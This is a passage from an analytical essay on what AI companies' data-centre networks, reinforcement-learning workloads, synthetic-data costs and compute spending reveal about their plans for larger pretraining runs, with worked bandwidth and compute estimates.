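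1. The software splits a batch of text among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model.
2. Each group runs its share of the text through the model and calculates a gradient, a list with one number for every weight that shows how to change that weight to reduce the error.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group changes its copy by the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch starts.

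No group can start the next batch until the exchange is complete, so one chip that is 10 per cent slower than the others slows the whole run by 10 per cent. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which utilisation fell from 40 to 30 per cent as more chips became slightly slow. Utilisation recovered after engineers removed those chips and restarted the run.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from an OpenAI pretraining job on 50,000 GPUs. A faulty optical part interrupted some of the connections of three of about 12,500 machines, and the entire job slowed by about a quarter for a minute.

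Doubling a cluster's size also halves the average time between failures, as an OpenAI engineer explains in a podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026). A single building can contain millions of optical links.

### How much data has to move

Chips in the same group need much faster links than separate groups do. A model with trillions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a group holds part of it and passes intermediate results to the others many times during each update. The groups exchange gradients only once per update. Engineers can therefore keep the heaviest traffic on the shortest links.

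Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives network speeds for the company's Fairwater data centres. Within a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. Between racks, each GPU has 800 gigabits per second in each direction, about a ninth as much. Araujo and colleagues measured 96 per cent of that between-rack speed on a similar network, with delays of 5 to 7 microseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of fibre, so a campus a thousand kilometres away adds at least 5 milliseconds of delay each way.

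Suppose that OpenAI split the 100-day run on 400,000 chips between two equal campuses. The model would have 5.4 trillion parameters and be trained on 107 trillion tokens. Larger batches mean fewer updates, and so fewer exchanges between the campuses, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve each update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* extrapolates from published experiments to put this limit at about 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, and assumes that it grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. For 107 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 250 million. The run would then need roughly 420,000 updates, or one every 20 seconds.

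If each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, and the exchange may lengthen an update by no more than 5 per cent, or one second, the link between the campuses needs a capacity of

5.4 × 10¹² parameters × 16 bits ÷ 1 second ≈ 8.6 × 10¹³ bits per second

in each direction, or 86 terabits per second. The 400,000 chips have about 3,700 times that capacity on the networks between their racks. In Epoch's design, one pair of fibres carries about 51 terabits per second, so two pairs would be enough.

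The bandwidth needed depends on the batch size and the model. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the link would need about 340 terabits per second, or seven pairs of fibres. Training the mixture-of-experts model suited to the same run, with 17.5 trillion parameters, would require about 430 terabits per second even with the largest useful batches. A cloud company can install either link.

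### Inference and reinforcement learning

Serving customers requires almost no network capacity between campuses. In the podcast, Mark Handley, who works on OpenAI's networks, said that the peaks and troughs in internet traffic even out because many people hold separate conversations. In training, he said, all the chips work on one task and need to communicate at the same time.

Suppose ten million people are each receiving answers at a hundred words a second. At about six bytes a word, the text totals 48 gigabits per second, less than a thousandth of the bandwidth the split pretraining run needs.

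Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because distant groups that generate rollouts need only fresh copies of the weights. Sending the 5.4 trillion weights to another campus within a minute would take about 1.4 terabits per second. Most rollouts come back as text, which is far smaller. A company that wanted extra computing for reinforcement learning could therefore put much of it on scattered sites with modest links.

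### Abilene and Colossus 2

OpenAI designed the network at Abilene with synchronous pretraining in mind. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which OpenAI developed over two years with Microsoft and four chip companies. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using a failed path within microseconds. Previously, a single failure could crash a training job or stall it for many seconds. OpenAI uses MRC at Abilene and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites.

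Besides the job on 50,000 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues describe a pretraining job on these networks that used 75,000. They do not say where either ran. An Abilene building holds 50,000 GPUs, so if the larger job ran there, it must have spanned at least two buildings.

The 50,000-GPU job ran on GB200s, which reached data centres in large numbers only in 2025, so OpenAI almost certainly ran it after training GPT-4.5. If the 75,000-GPU job also used GB200s and ran for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it used about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the higher estimate for GPT-4.5. The job could also have been much shorter than 100 days.

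Even the larger job would have used less than a fifth of Abilene. With two layers of switches, the network's standard design connects about 131,000 GPUs, less than a third of the campus's 400,000. A run on the whole campus would need another layer of switches or links between separate clusters. Araujo and colleagues say they have extended their method to send data between clusters.

The network has uses besides running one giant job. Araujo and colleagues wanted every part of the cluster to reach every other part at full speed partly because this makes it easier to choose where each job runs. OpenAI notes that several jobs can share the cluster without slowing each other down. NVIDIA, which helped develop MRC, describes both Abilene and Fairwater as purpose-built for "training and deploying" leading models. The network is therefore good evidence that OpenAI expected to keep pretraining on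 a very large scale, but not that it planned a single run on all of Abilene.

At Colossus 2, outsiders know more about the power supply than about the network. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called the site a single training cluster. They estimated its capacity by counting 119 cooling units outside the warehouse, and tracked its power supply through a turbine company's reports. This evidence doesn't show whether the chips work on one job or many. A single cluster is plausible, though, because housing the racks in one warehouse of a million square feet allows short cables between them.

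### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with a fibre network called the AI WAN, and it plans to add more sites. The Atlanta site started operating in October 2025 and is about 700 miles from the Wisconsin one, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft designed the network for AI and does not share it with general cloud traffic.

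Microsoft's managers say the sites are meant to train one model together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, who works on the company's cloud infrastructure, describes them as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that training now needs multiple data centres. The article says the sites are far apart because of where land and power are available, so the distance does not mean that Microsoft has given up on large runs.

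The same articles mention other purposes. Microsoft wrote that it built Fairwater "with fungibility in mind", because training now includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as pretraining. The AI WAN also lets Microsoft assign jobs to whichever site has free chips. Moving a job from one site to another requires much less network capacity than running one synchronous job on both. Microsoft's articles give the length of fibre added in a year, 120,000 miles, but not the capacity between the two campuses, which would be more useful for telling these purposes apart. They also don't name any model trained across both campuses.

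In September 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Patel and colleagues reported that Microsoft and OpenAI intended to connect several very large campuses and carry out training runs across the country. Fourteen months later, Microsoft still said it was building for that purpose.

### Google's campuses and GPT-4.5

Google spreads its training over groups of mid-sized campuses. Patel and colleagues describe three sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth in Lincoln, about 50 miles away. All four were getting faster fibre links. They expected the four sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025. The Ohio forecast may have been somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI's figures for the New Albany and Columbus campuses add up to 636 MW, so a third campus would have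 to supply more than 350 MW to reach a gigawatt.

Google has trained models over such links. Patel and colleagues say it trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, using software that divides a synchronous run among campuses in the same region. Epoch AI also reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus, and that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, each processing part of every batch. Judging companies' belief in pretraining by the size of their largest campus would wrongly rank Google far below xAI.

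OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-4.5, the model that had started the doubts about pretraining. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a company video that the computing the model needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI used what he called multicluster training (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the video). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* likewise refers to Microsoft "supercomputers" in the plural. Neither statement gives the distance between the clusters, which could have been in neighbouring buildings or different states.

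By early 2025, OpenAI knew that it could pretrain a model on more than one cluster, but that doing so was difficult. Tootoonchian said that his team could barely keep up with the previous way of running such jobs. For the next tenfold increase, he most wanted fault tolerance, including a network that keeps working without his attention, and MRC provides much of that. But OpenAI began developing MRC in about the spring of 2024, so the project does not show that the company decided on a larger run after seeing GPT-4.5's reception.

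### Pretraining with fewer exchanges

Researchers have also found ways to train with much less communication. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and makes many updates alone, using its own share of the data. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved and average the changes. In its simplest form,

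new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change across sites

Every site then continues from the new shared weights. With 100 local updates between exchanges, the two campuses in the example would exchange data about every 34 minutes instead of every 20 seconds. For the same 5 per cent delay, they would need less than 1 terabit per second of bandwidth instead of 86.

The sites' weights drift apart between exchanges, which could make the finished model worse. In published tests, this drift has done little or no harm. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo and its extensions have worked in pretraining for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication. In these tests, DiLoCo with up to eight copies of the model matched ordinary training at predicting text. But according to the paper,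 researchers have mostly compared errors in predicting text, and know less about how such models perform on practical tasks after further training.

Later work suggests that model size may not be an obstacle. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites a study in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew, and in some settings beat ordinary training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) adapted the approach to models of more than 100 billion parameters. The model in the example is about fifty times larger, so published results do not show that the method works for the largest runs. AI companies may know more than they publish. Patel and colleagues noted that these companies had practically stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going despite faults.

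The 2026 versions, including *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, deal mainly with waiting and failures. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets the sites' weights differ slightly instead of making them identical at every exchange, so the chips spend less time idle. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* schedules the exchanges around the traffic of paying customers on the same network. If such scheduling becomes common, a site that serves the public could also take part in pretraining without special links.

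### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

A company may not need low-communication methods to use distant sites. Epoch AI worked out how to do an ordinary synchronous run on 10 gigawatts, more than any campus now has. Its hypothetical network puts a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, which have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, and connects the sites in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

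Epoch assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Each update would take 4.8 seconds. The sites would exchange gradients over links of 6,000 terabits per second, some 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The exchange would take

(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

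where the last term is the time light needs to travel 4,800 kilometres. Even if the chips did nothing useful during the exchange, a 100-day run would take only about five days longer.

Epoch estimates that the network's fibre, installation and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks. Patel and colleagues point out that long-distance links also need amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometres and expensive equipment to send and receive the light. But even a network that cost ten times as much would add less than 2 per cent to the total.

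Epoch chose a pure pretraining run because it is the hardest kind of work to spread across sites. It expects a company with that much computing power to use much of it for rollouts and synthetic data, which are easier to spread out. The design is a calculation that nobody has tested at anything like this size. In 2025, though, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

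Nesov's argument about OpenAI's sites is much weaker if a company that believes in larger pretraining could scatter its campuses because it can't get enough power in one place. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 MW or more, according to Epoch, and utilities fear that a single huge customer might go bankrupt. Limited power could also explain why OpenAI decided to put Abilene's extra capacity elsewhere.

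### Other reasons for one large campus

A single large campus doesn't prove much about pretraining. A developer who finds cheap land and plenty of power has a reason to put as many chips there as possible, because one substation, gas pipeline or set of permits can serve all of them. xAI bought the Colossus 2 warehouse in March 2025 and, a few months later, a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed gas turbines. Solaris, which rents out turbines, expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, which left roughly 900 MW for the new site. With that much power nearby, xAI had a reason to keep adding chips at Colossus 2 whether it planned to use them for pretraining or for something else.

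Even a company that wanted only to run inference could reasonably choose a gigawatt site if the power was cheap and the company could accept having so much of its service depend on one location.

Large runs are still easier on one campus. A link between distant sites can fail, and engineers have to coordinate schedules and saved copies of the weights across several sites. Epoch also thinks a single campus is safer if training methods change, because methods that need heavy communication would work only there. A company unsure how it will train models in 2028 might therefore pay extra for one site.

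### Which features are most informative

The capacity of the links between campuses distinguishes the possible uses much better than the size or number of the campuses. The table applies the assumptions above to two campuses with a total of 400,000 chips. Every row except the first uses the model with 5.4 trillion parameters.

| Use of the two campuses | What crosses the link | Capacity needed in one direction |
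|---|---|---|
| Synchronous pretraining, mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 trillion parameters | 35 terabytes every 13 seconds | About 430 terabits per second |
| Synchronous pretraining, ordinary model | 10.8 terabytes every 20 seconds | About 86 terabits per second |
| Reinforcement learning with distant rollouts | 10.8 terabytes, delivered within a minute | About 1.4 terabits per second |
| Pretraining with DiLoCo, 100 local updates | 10.8 terabytes every 34 minutes | About 0.8 terabits per second |
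| Ten million customers reading at once | Text | About 0.05 terabits per second |

A link of several hundred terabits per second between two campuses, reserved for AI, would be hard to explain by the need to serve customers or generate rollouts. It would also be evidence of a belief in *larger* pretraining runs. A company can already fit a run of Grok 4's size on part of one gigawatt-scale campus, so it needs to join two such campuses only for a far larger run. By contrast, a fast network inside a building is also useful for pretraining at today's scale and for the part of reinforcement learning that updates the weights.

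The equipment connected to the fibres is a better guide to intended use than the number of fibres in the ground. Digging the trench is most of the cost, so companies often lay hundreds more pairs than they need. Microsoft had acquired some of its 120,000 miles of fibre years before.

Even a very fast link is also weaker evidence of belief in larger pretraining if it is cheap. A company that gave larger pretraining only a small chance might add 1 or 2 per cent to the price of its sites to keep the possibility open. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a costly network raised the probability that a company believed in larger pretraining from 50 to 75 per cent, because only 20 per cent of non-believers would have built it. If 40 per cent of non-believers would build a cheap link, the probability rises only to 60 per cent. The absence of such a link is weaker evidence still, since the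 company might have enough room on one campus or plan to use something like DiLoCo.

Equipment that smooths a site's power use is another possible sign that the site is meant for large synchronous runs. In such a run, all the chips calculate and then wait at about the same moments, so the site's power use swings up and down. A site that serves many independent customers should have smaller swings. Araujo and colleagues start large jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the grid. To reduce the swings, Microsoft has developed on-site energy storage, limits on the chips' own power use, and software that gives the chips extra work during lulls. The equipment is useful evidence mainly where a company explains what it is for, because batteries have other uses. The ones near Colossus 2, for example, help to manage the power from Southaven.

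Of the network links companies have announced, Microsoft's AI WAN comes closest to one that only larger pretraining would require. But Microsoft built it for its own AI teams as well as for OpenAI, so it is stronger evidence of what Microsoft expected than of what OpenAI expected.

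## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data as reasons to build

Microsoft said it designed its Fairwater sites for reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as pretraining. The company's AI team, Microsoft AI, later described its reinforcement learning in detail in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model it trained from scratch.

### One step of reinforcement learning

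Microsoft's system repeats the following cycle thousands of times.

1. A control program picks a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer.
2. Inference servers generate 16 rollouts, and a program or another model scores each one. If the model succeeds too often or too rarely, the system drops the task.
3. For the remaining tasks, the servers generate 128 more rollouts. A rollout for a programming task may alternate many times between writing text and running code.
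4. The system compares each rollout's score with the average for the same task.
5. A separate group of chips, the learner, adjusts the weights to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
6. Every few updates, the learner sends the new weights to the inference servers.

Suppose 32 of the 128 rollouts solve a problem, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 128 had succeeded, every difference from the average would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Using the first 16 rollouts to find such problems early takes little compute.

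In Microsoft's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 GB300 chips generated rollouts, and only 768 updated the weights. Generation needed more chips even though generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6. This is because the system discards some rollouts, and memory speed keeps utilisation low during generation. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for RL in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The appendix to their article gives only 1 to 10 per cent for RL, so these figures are rough.

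The effect on the hardware is

generation's share of chip time = (2d ÷ g) ÷ (2d ÷ g + 6 ÷ u)

where d is the number of tokens generated for each token used in training, g is the utilisation during generation, and u is the utilisation during the weight update. If g is 5 per cent, u is 30 per cent and the learner uses every token, generation takes two thirds of the chip time. If the system discards half the tokens, generation takes 80 per cent, close to the 84 per cent of chips that Microsoft assigned to it.

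Smaller experiments have found a more even split. In an example from *CTRL* (2026), rollouts took 56 per cent of each step, the weight update took 39 per cent, and switching between the two took 5 per cent. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), updating the weights takes about as long as generating the rollouts in practice, and generation dominates only if rollouts are very long and the training is light. Microsoft's rollouts could run to 128,000 tokens, so its job was closer to that extreme, and most of the hardware in a large RL job of this kind is doing inference.

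### Rollouts on other machines

In the simplest form of RL, generation and training alternate. A batch is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes, and until then most of the GPUs sit idle, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains. In an asynchronous design, the learner trains on finished rollouts while the servers keep generating more, so the servers sometimes use slightly old weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports its best results when the learner could run up to eight updates ahead of the servers.

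Once the learner and the rollouts run at the same time, they can use different chips. *RollArt* (2025) describes a typical arrangement with Nvidia H800s for the learner, H20s for the rollouts, and ordinary processors for the programs that rollouts call. The H20 calculates more slowly than the H800 but has fast memory, which suits rollouts. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) presents a method for dividing an RL job among different types of GPU, so a company could also use older chips for some of the work.

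The machines can be far apart too, since the learner only has to send the servers new weights, as *AuroraRL* (2026) points out. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with 16 GPUs for training in one data centre and 8 for rollouts in another, linked by ordinary network connections of 200 gigabits per second per machine. The test was tiny, but it matched a real situation in which a company has spare inference capacity elsewhere. *RLBoost* (2025) even uses cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. A machine that joins midway fetches the latest weights and starts work.

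An RL job can also share machines with paying customers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single pool of inference servers that handles requests from customers and staff, tests, and RL rollouts, while the learner runs on separate GPUs. A company with such a system could buy enough chips to meet customers' peak demand and use them for rollouts when demand falls.

RL is therefore a good reason to buy a lot of computing power, but a weak reason to put it all in one coherent cluster. If a company used all of Abilene for one RL job and split the chips as Microsoft did, about 63,000 of the 400,000 GPUs would update the weights and need the fastest network, while the other 337,000 could be almost anywhere.

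### How returns to reinforcement learning grow

A company would build for RL only if it expected more RL to produce better models. Khatri's team, most of whom worked at Meta or had done the research there, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200s to measure how performance grows with RL compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

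R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best method. With that value, the model makes 90 per cent of its possible gain when C is three times M, and 99 per cent when C is ten times M.

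For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The ceiling was 0.61, but ceilings depend on the method. Before they combined all their improvements, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised it, although they slowed early progress.

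In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget of rollouts, which equals the number of problems in each batch times the rollouts per problem times the number of weight updates. Using about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200s and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they found that larger budgets favoured more rollouts per problem. On hard problems, a model needs many attempts to produce a rare success that it can learn from. But the best number of rollouts per problem stopped rising at 512, even at high budgets, although they tested up to 2,048. They think such a limit is to be expected when the model and the set of problems stay the same.

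Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained game-playing programs in two simulated worlds for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They could predict the results of larger experiments from ones that used a hundredth of the compute. But in one of the worlds, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that not every RL environment has a scaling law.

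All these experiments are small compared with what the new sites could run. Abilene's 400,000 GPUs could do Khatri's longest run in 15 minutes and the whole study in about an hour. AI companies may know from their own work how RL behaves at larger scales, but outsiders have to extrapolate a long way. The published curves suggest that a company can't keep making gains by adding RL compute to the same model and problems, and that it needs better methods, new problems or a stronger model.

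### How much of training is reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI. RL compute has grown quickly since then. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

| Model | RL compute compared with pretraining | Source |
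|---|---|---|
| Most models before September 2024 | About 1% (all training after pretraining) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% (100,000 H800 GPU-hours) | Khatri and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord, from a chart by xAI |

The last figure comes from xAI's launch video of July 2025, as Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes it in *How Well Does RL Scale?* In October 2025, Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that level, but thought they were probably close. A month later, Sutskever repeated a second-hand claim that RL had overtaken pretraining, which, if true, would put them past that level.

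These comparisons depend heavily on the unit. The DeepSeek figure seems to compare GPU-hours. If xAI's chart compares FLOP, Grok 4's reinforcement learning (RL) needed more chip time than its pretraining. It would have needed twice as much at the midpoints of the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text, which are 12.5 per cent utilisation for RL and 25 per cent for pretraining. If the chart compares GPU-hours, RL probably involved fewer operations than pretraining.

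Microsoft's model gives some idea of the balance between pretraining and RL in 2026. Microsoft pretrained it on about 8,000 GB200s at a single site. Interruptions and slowdowns took up 51 hours, about a tenth of the run's total time, so the run must have lasted about three weeks and used roughly four million GPU-hours. The largest RL job, on 4,864 chips, would have used as many GPU-hours in about five weeks. Microsoft also used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety, before combining them.

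### Ord's case against more reinforcement learning

Ord argued that RL was close to becoming too expensive to scale further. His main evidence was a chart that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much inference compute, the model's score on a maths competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, but with 100 times as much RL compute, it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing that the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

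Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times as much training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, was equivalent to about 1,000 times as much inference. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching that step would take a million times as much RL compute.

Increases like that were practical only while RL was a tiny part of training. When RL used a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raised the total by about 9 per cent. If each uses one unit of compute, the same tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

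*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers a reason for the poor returns. Per hour of training, RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for a model to learn from as pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets a correction from every token of text, whereas an RL rollout of 100,000 tokens may provide only a single score.

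Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but not the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, so Ord estimated the slope from a few points. Better methods also change the slope. Khatri's best method improved more than twice as fast as the older GRPO, though at much smaller scales. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small share of costs. Epoch also notes that much of the later work extended RL beyond maths and programming, the value of which would not show up in a chart of maths scores.

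Epoch's objections cast doubt on the exact ratio, but RL is still expensive to expand once it costs as much as pretraining. Companies that kept ordering chips for RL after that point must have expected better returns than Ord did, or new tasks valuable enough to justify poor returns. Ord's figures also suggest that larger pretraining would be a better use of a new site than more RL, as long as there is enough text. He did not draw that conclusion, because he thought the gains from larger pretraining had already stalled.

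### Whether reinforcement learning needs larger pretraining

If RL works better on a more heavily pretrained model, a company that plans to do far more RL has a reason to do larger pretraining runs too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of that premise so far in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because pretraining a large language model many times would have cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them further on examples of worked-out moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

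The share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt followed the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the model's error at the end of pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. f(L) is the score at the reference amount of RL, and it was higher for models with a lower pretraining error. The rank correlation between that score and the error was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, where 1 would mean that the error ranked the models perfectly. g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grew with the amount of pretraining data. More pretraining therefore gave a model a higher score at the reference amount of RL and let it improve faster as RL increased.

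Shen and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share of FLOP rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter model, which needed a larger budget. On these figures, pretraining compute should keep growing even as its share falls. For example, if a budget grows tenfold from 100 units to 1,000 and RL's share rises from 20 to 28 per cent, RL grows from 20 units to 280, while pretraining grows ninefold, from 80 units to 720.

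Pretraining mattered even more when a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle. RL did little to increase the number of puzzles that the larger models could solve at least once, and additional pretraining often helped more than RL did.

The team found the same pattern in a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, mostly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and trained each with RL on maths problems. The versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. These experiments were all far smaller than commercial training runs. The largest budget in the team's simulations was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the estimate for Grok 4, and the best split could be quite different at commercial scale.

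In Khatri's study, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, did better than the 8-billion-parameter model after only a sixth as much RL compute. The two models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that a developer can use less RL compute by starting with a stronger model.

OpenAI's choices in 2024 and 2025 are evidence on the other side. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI chose to extend RL on a smaller model for GPT-5, partly because large models are slower to run, so RL on them takes more time and compute. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods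 let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the results of spending $200 million and $2 million. RL was replacing pretraining, so a company could believe strongly in RL while cutting back on pretraining.

That substitution worked because RL started with very little compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, doubling it takes far more compute than before, and a stronger pretrained model becomes a better use of that compute because it makes every rollout more useful. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but thought the increase could come from either pretraining or RL.

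The strength of an order for RL as evidence of a company's belief in larger pretraining therefore depends on when the site was due to open. Chips for immediate use in early 2025 could have been for RL on an existing model. By 2027 or 2028, if the chess results hold at larger scales, more RL would be most effective on larger pretrained models, so an order for a site due to open then is moderate evidence of that belief. The evidence is weaker if the company expected its new RL tasks to be so valuable that it could keep using the models it had.

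### The cost of synthetic data

The link to pretraining is more direct when a company generates text for its next pretraining run. The cost depends on the model that writes the text, called the teacher, and on how much of its output the developer throws away:

compute to generate = 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens kept × drafts per kept token

Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters produces 10 trillion tokens that the developer keeps, and writes ten drafts for each one. The cost is

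2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ × 10 = 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the estimate for GPT-4's training. Training a new model of the same size once on the 10 trillion tokens would take only 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third as much. With a single draft, generating the text takes a third as much compute as training on it. A teacher that rewrites existing pages must also read them, but it can read each page once for all ten drafts, which adds only about a tenth to the compute for generation if the drafts are as long as the original.

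Even the more compute-intensive version would take Abilene only about nine days at 10 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers. But a much larger pretraining run would need much more text. Generating 100 trillion synthetic tokens for a run on the whole of Abilene would take 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the same teacher, or about 93 days, nearly as long as the 100-day run itself. The developer could generate the text beforehand on any chips it had.

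The compute behind synthetic data is hard to classify. Epoch AI has asked whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. A company could do a very large pretraining run mainly to produce a teacher model that it never releases. Outsiders who judged the company only by its released models would then underestimate its belief in larger pretraining runs.

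Some developers mix synthetic text with web text in pretraining. Microsoft AI wanted its model to learn from human knowledge instead of imitating other models, so it used no synthetic text in the 30 trillion tokens of its main pretraining phase and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. It later used model-written text when it trained the final model on rollouts from its three specialist models. A company that buys chips to generate synthetic data may therefore not be planning to use that data in pretraining.

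The amount of synthetic text is a better guide to its purpose. Pretraining uses tens of trillions of tokens, while later stages usually need far less. A company planning to generate text on that scale would almost certainly be preparing for pretraining.

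## What company accounts show about training and inference

AI companies don't publish how much text they generate for pretraining, but some of their spending on computing has become public. This spending is split between serving customers and developing models. If a company bought its chips mainly to serve customers, most of the spending should go to that.

### OpenAI in the year of GPT-4.5

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, the year it trained GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of this went to R&D and about $2 billion to inference. The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists also saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two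 years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing for 2024. It combined training with research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

These steps leave some room for error. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, its R&D compute cost $6 billion. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. The Information later reported that inference and hosting cost $2.4 billion in 2024, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). Inference therefore made up between a quarter and a third of OpenAI's compute spending.

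Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run from the size of the cluster:

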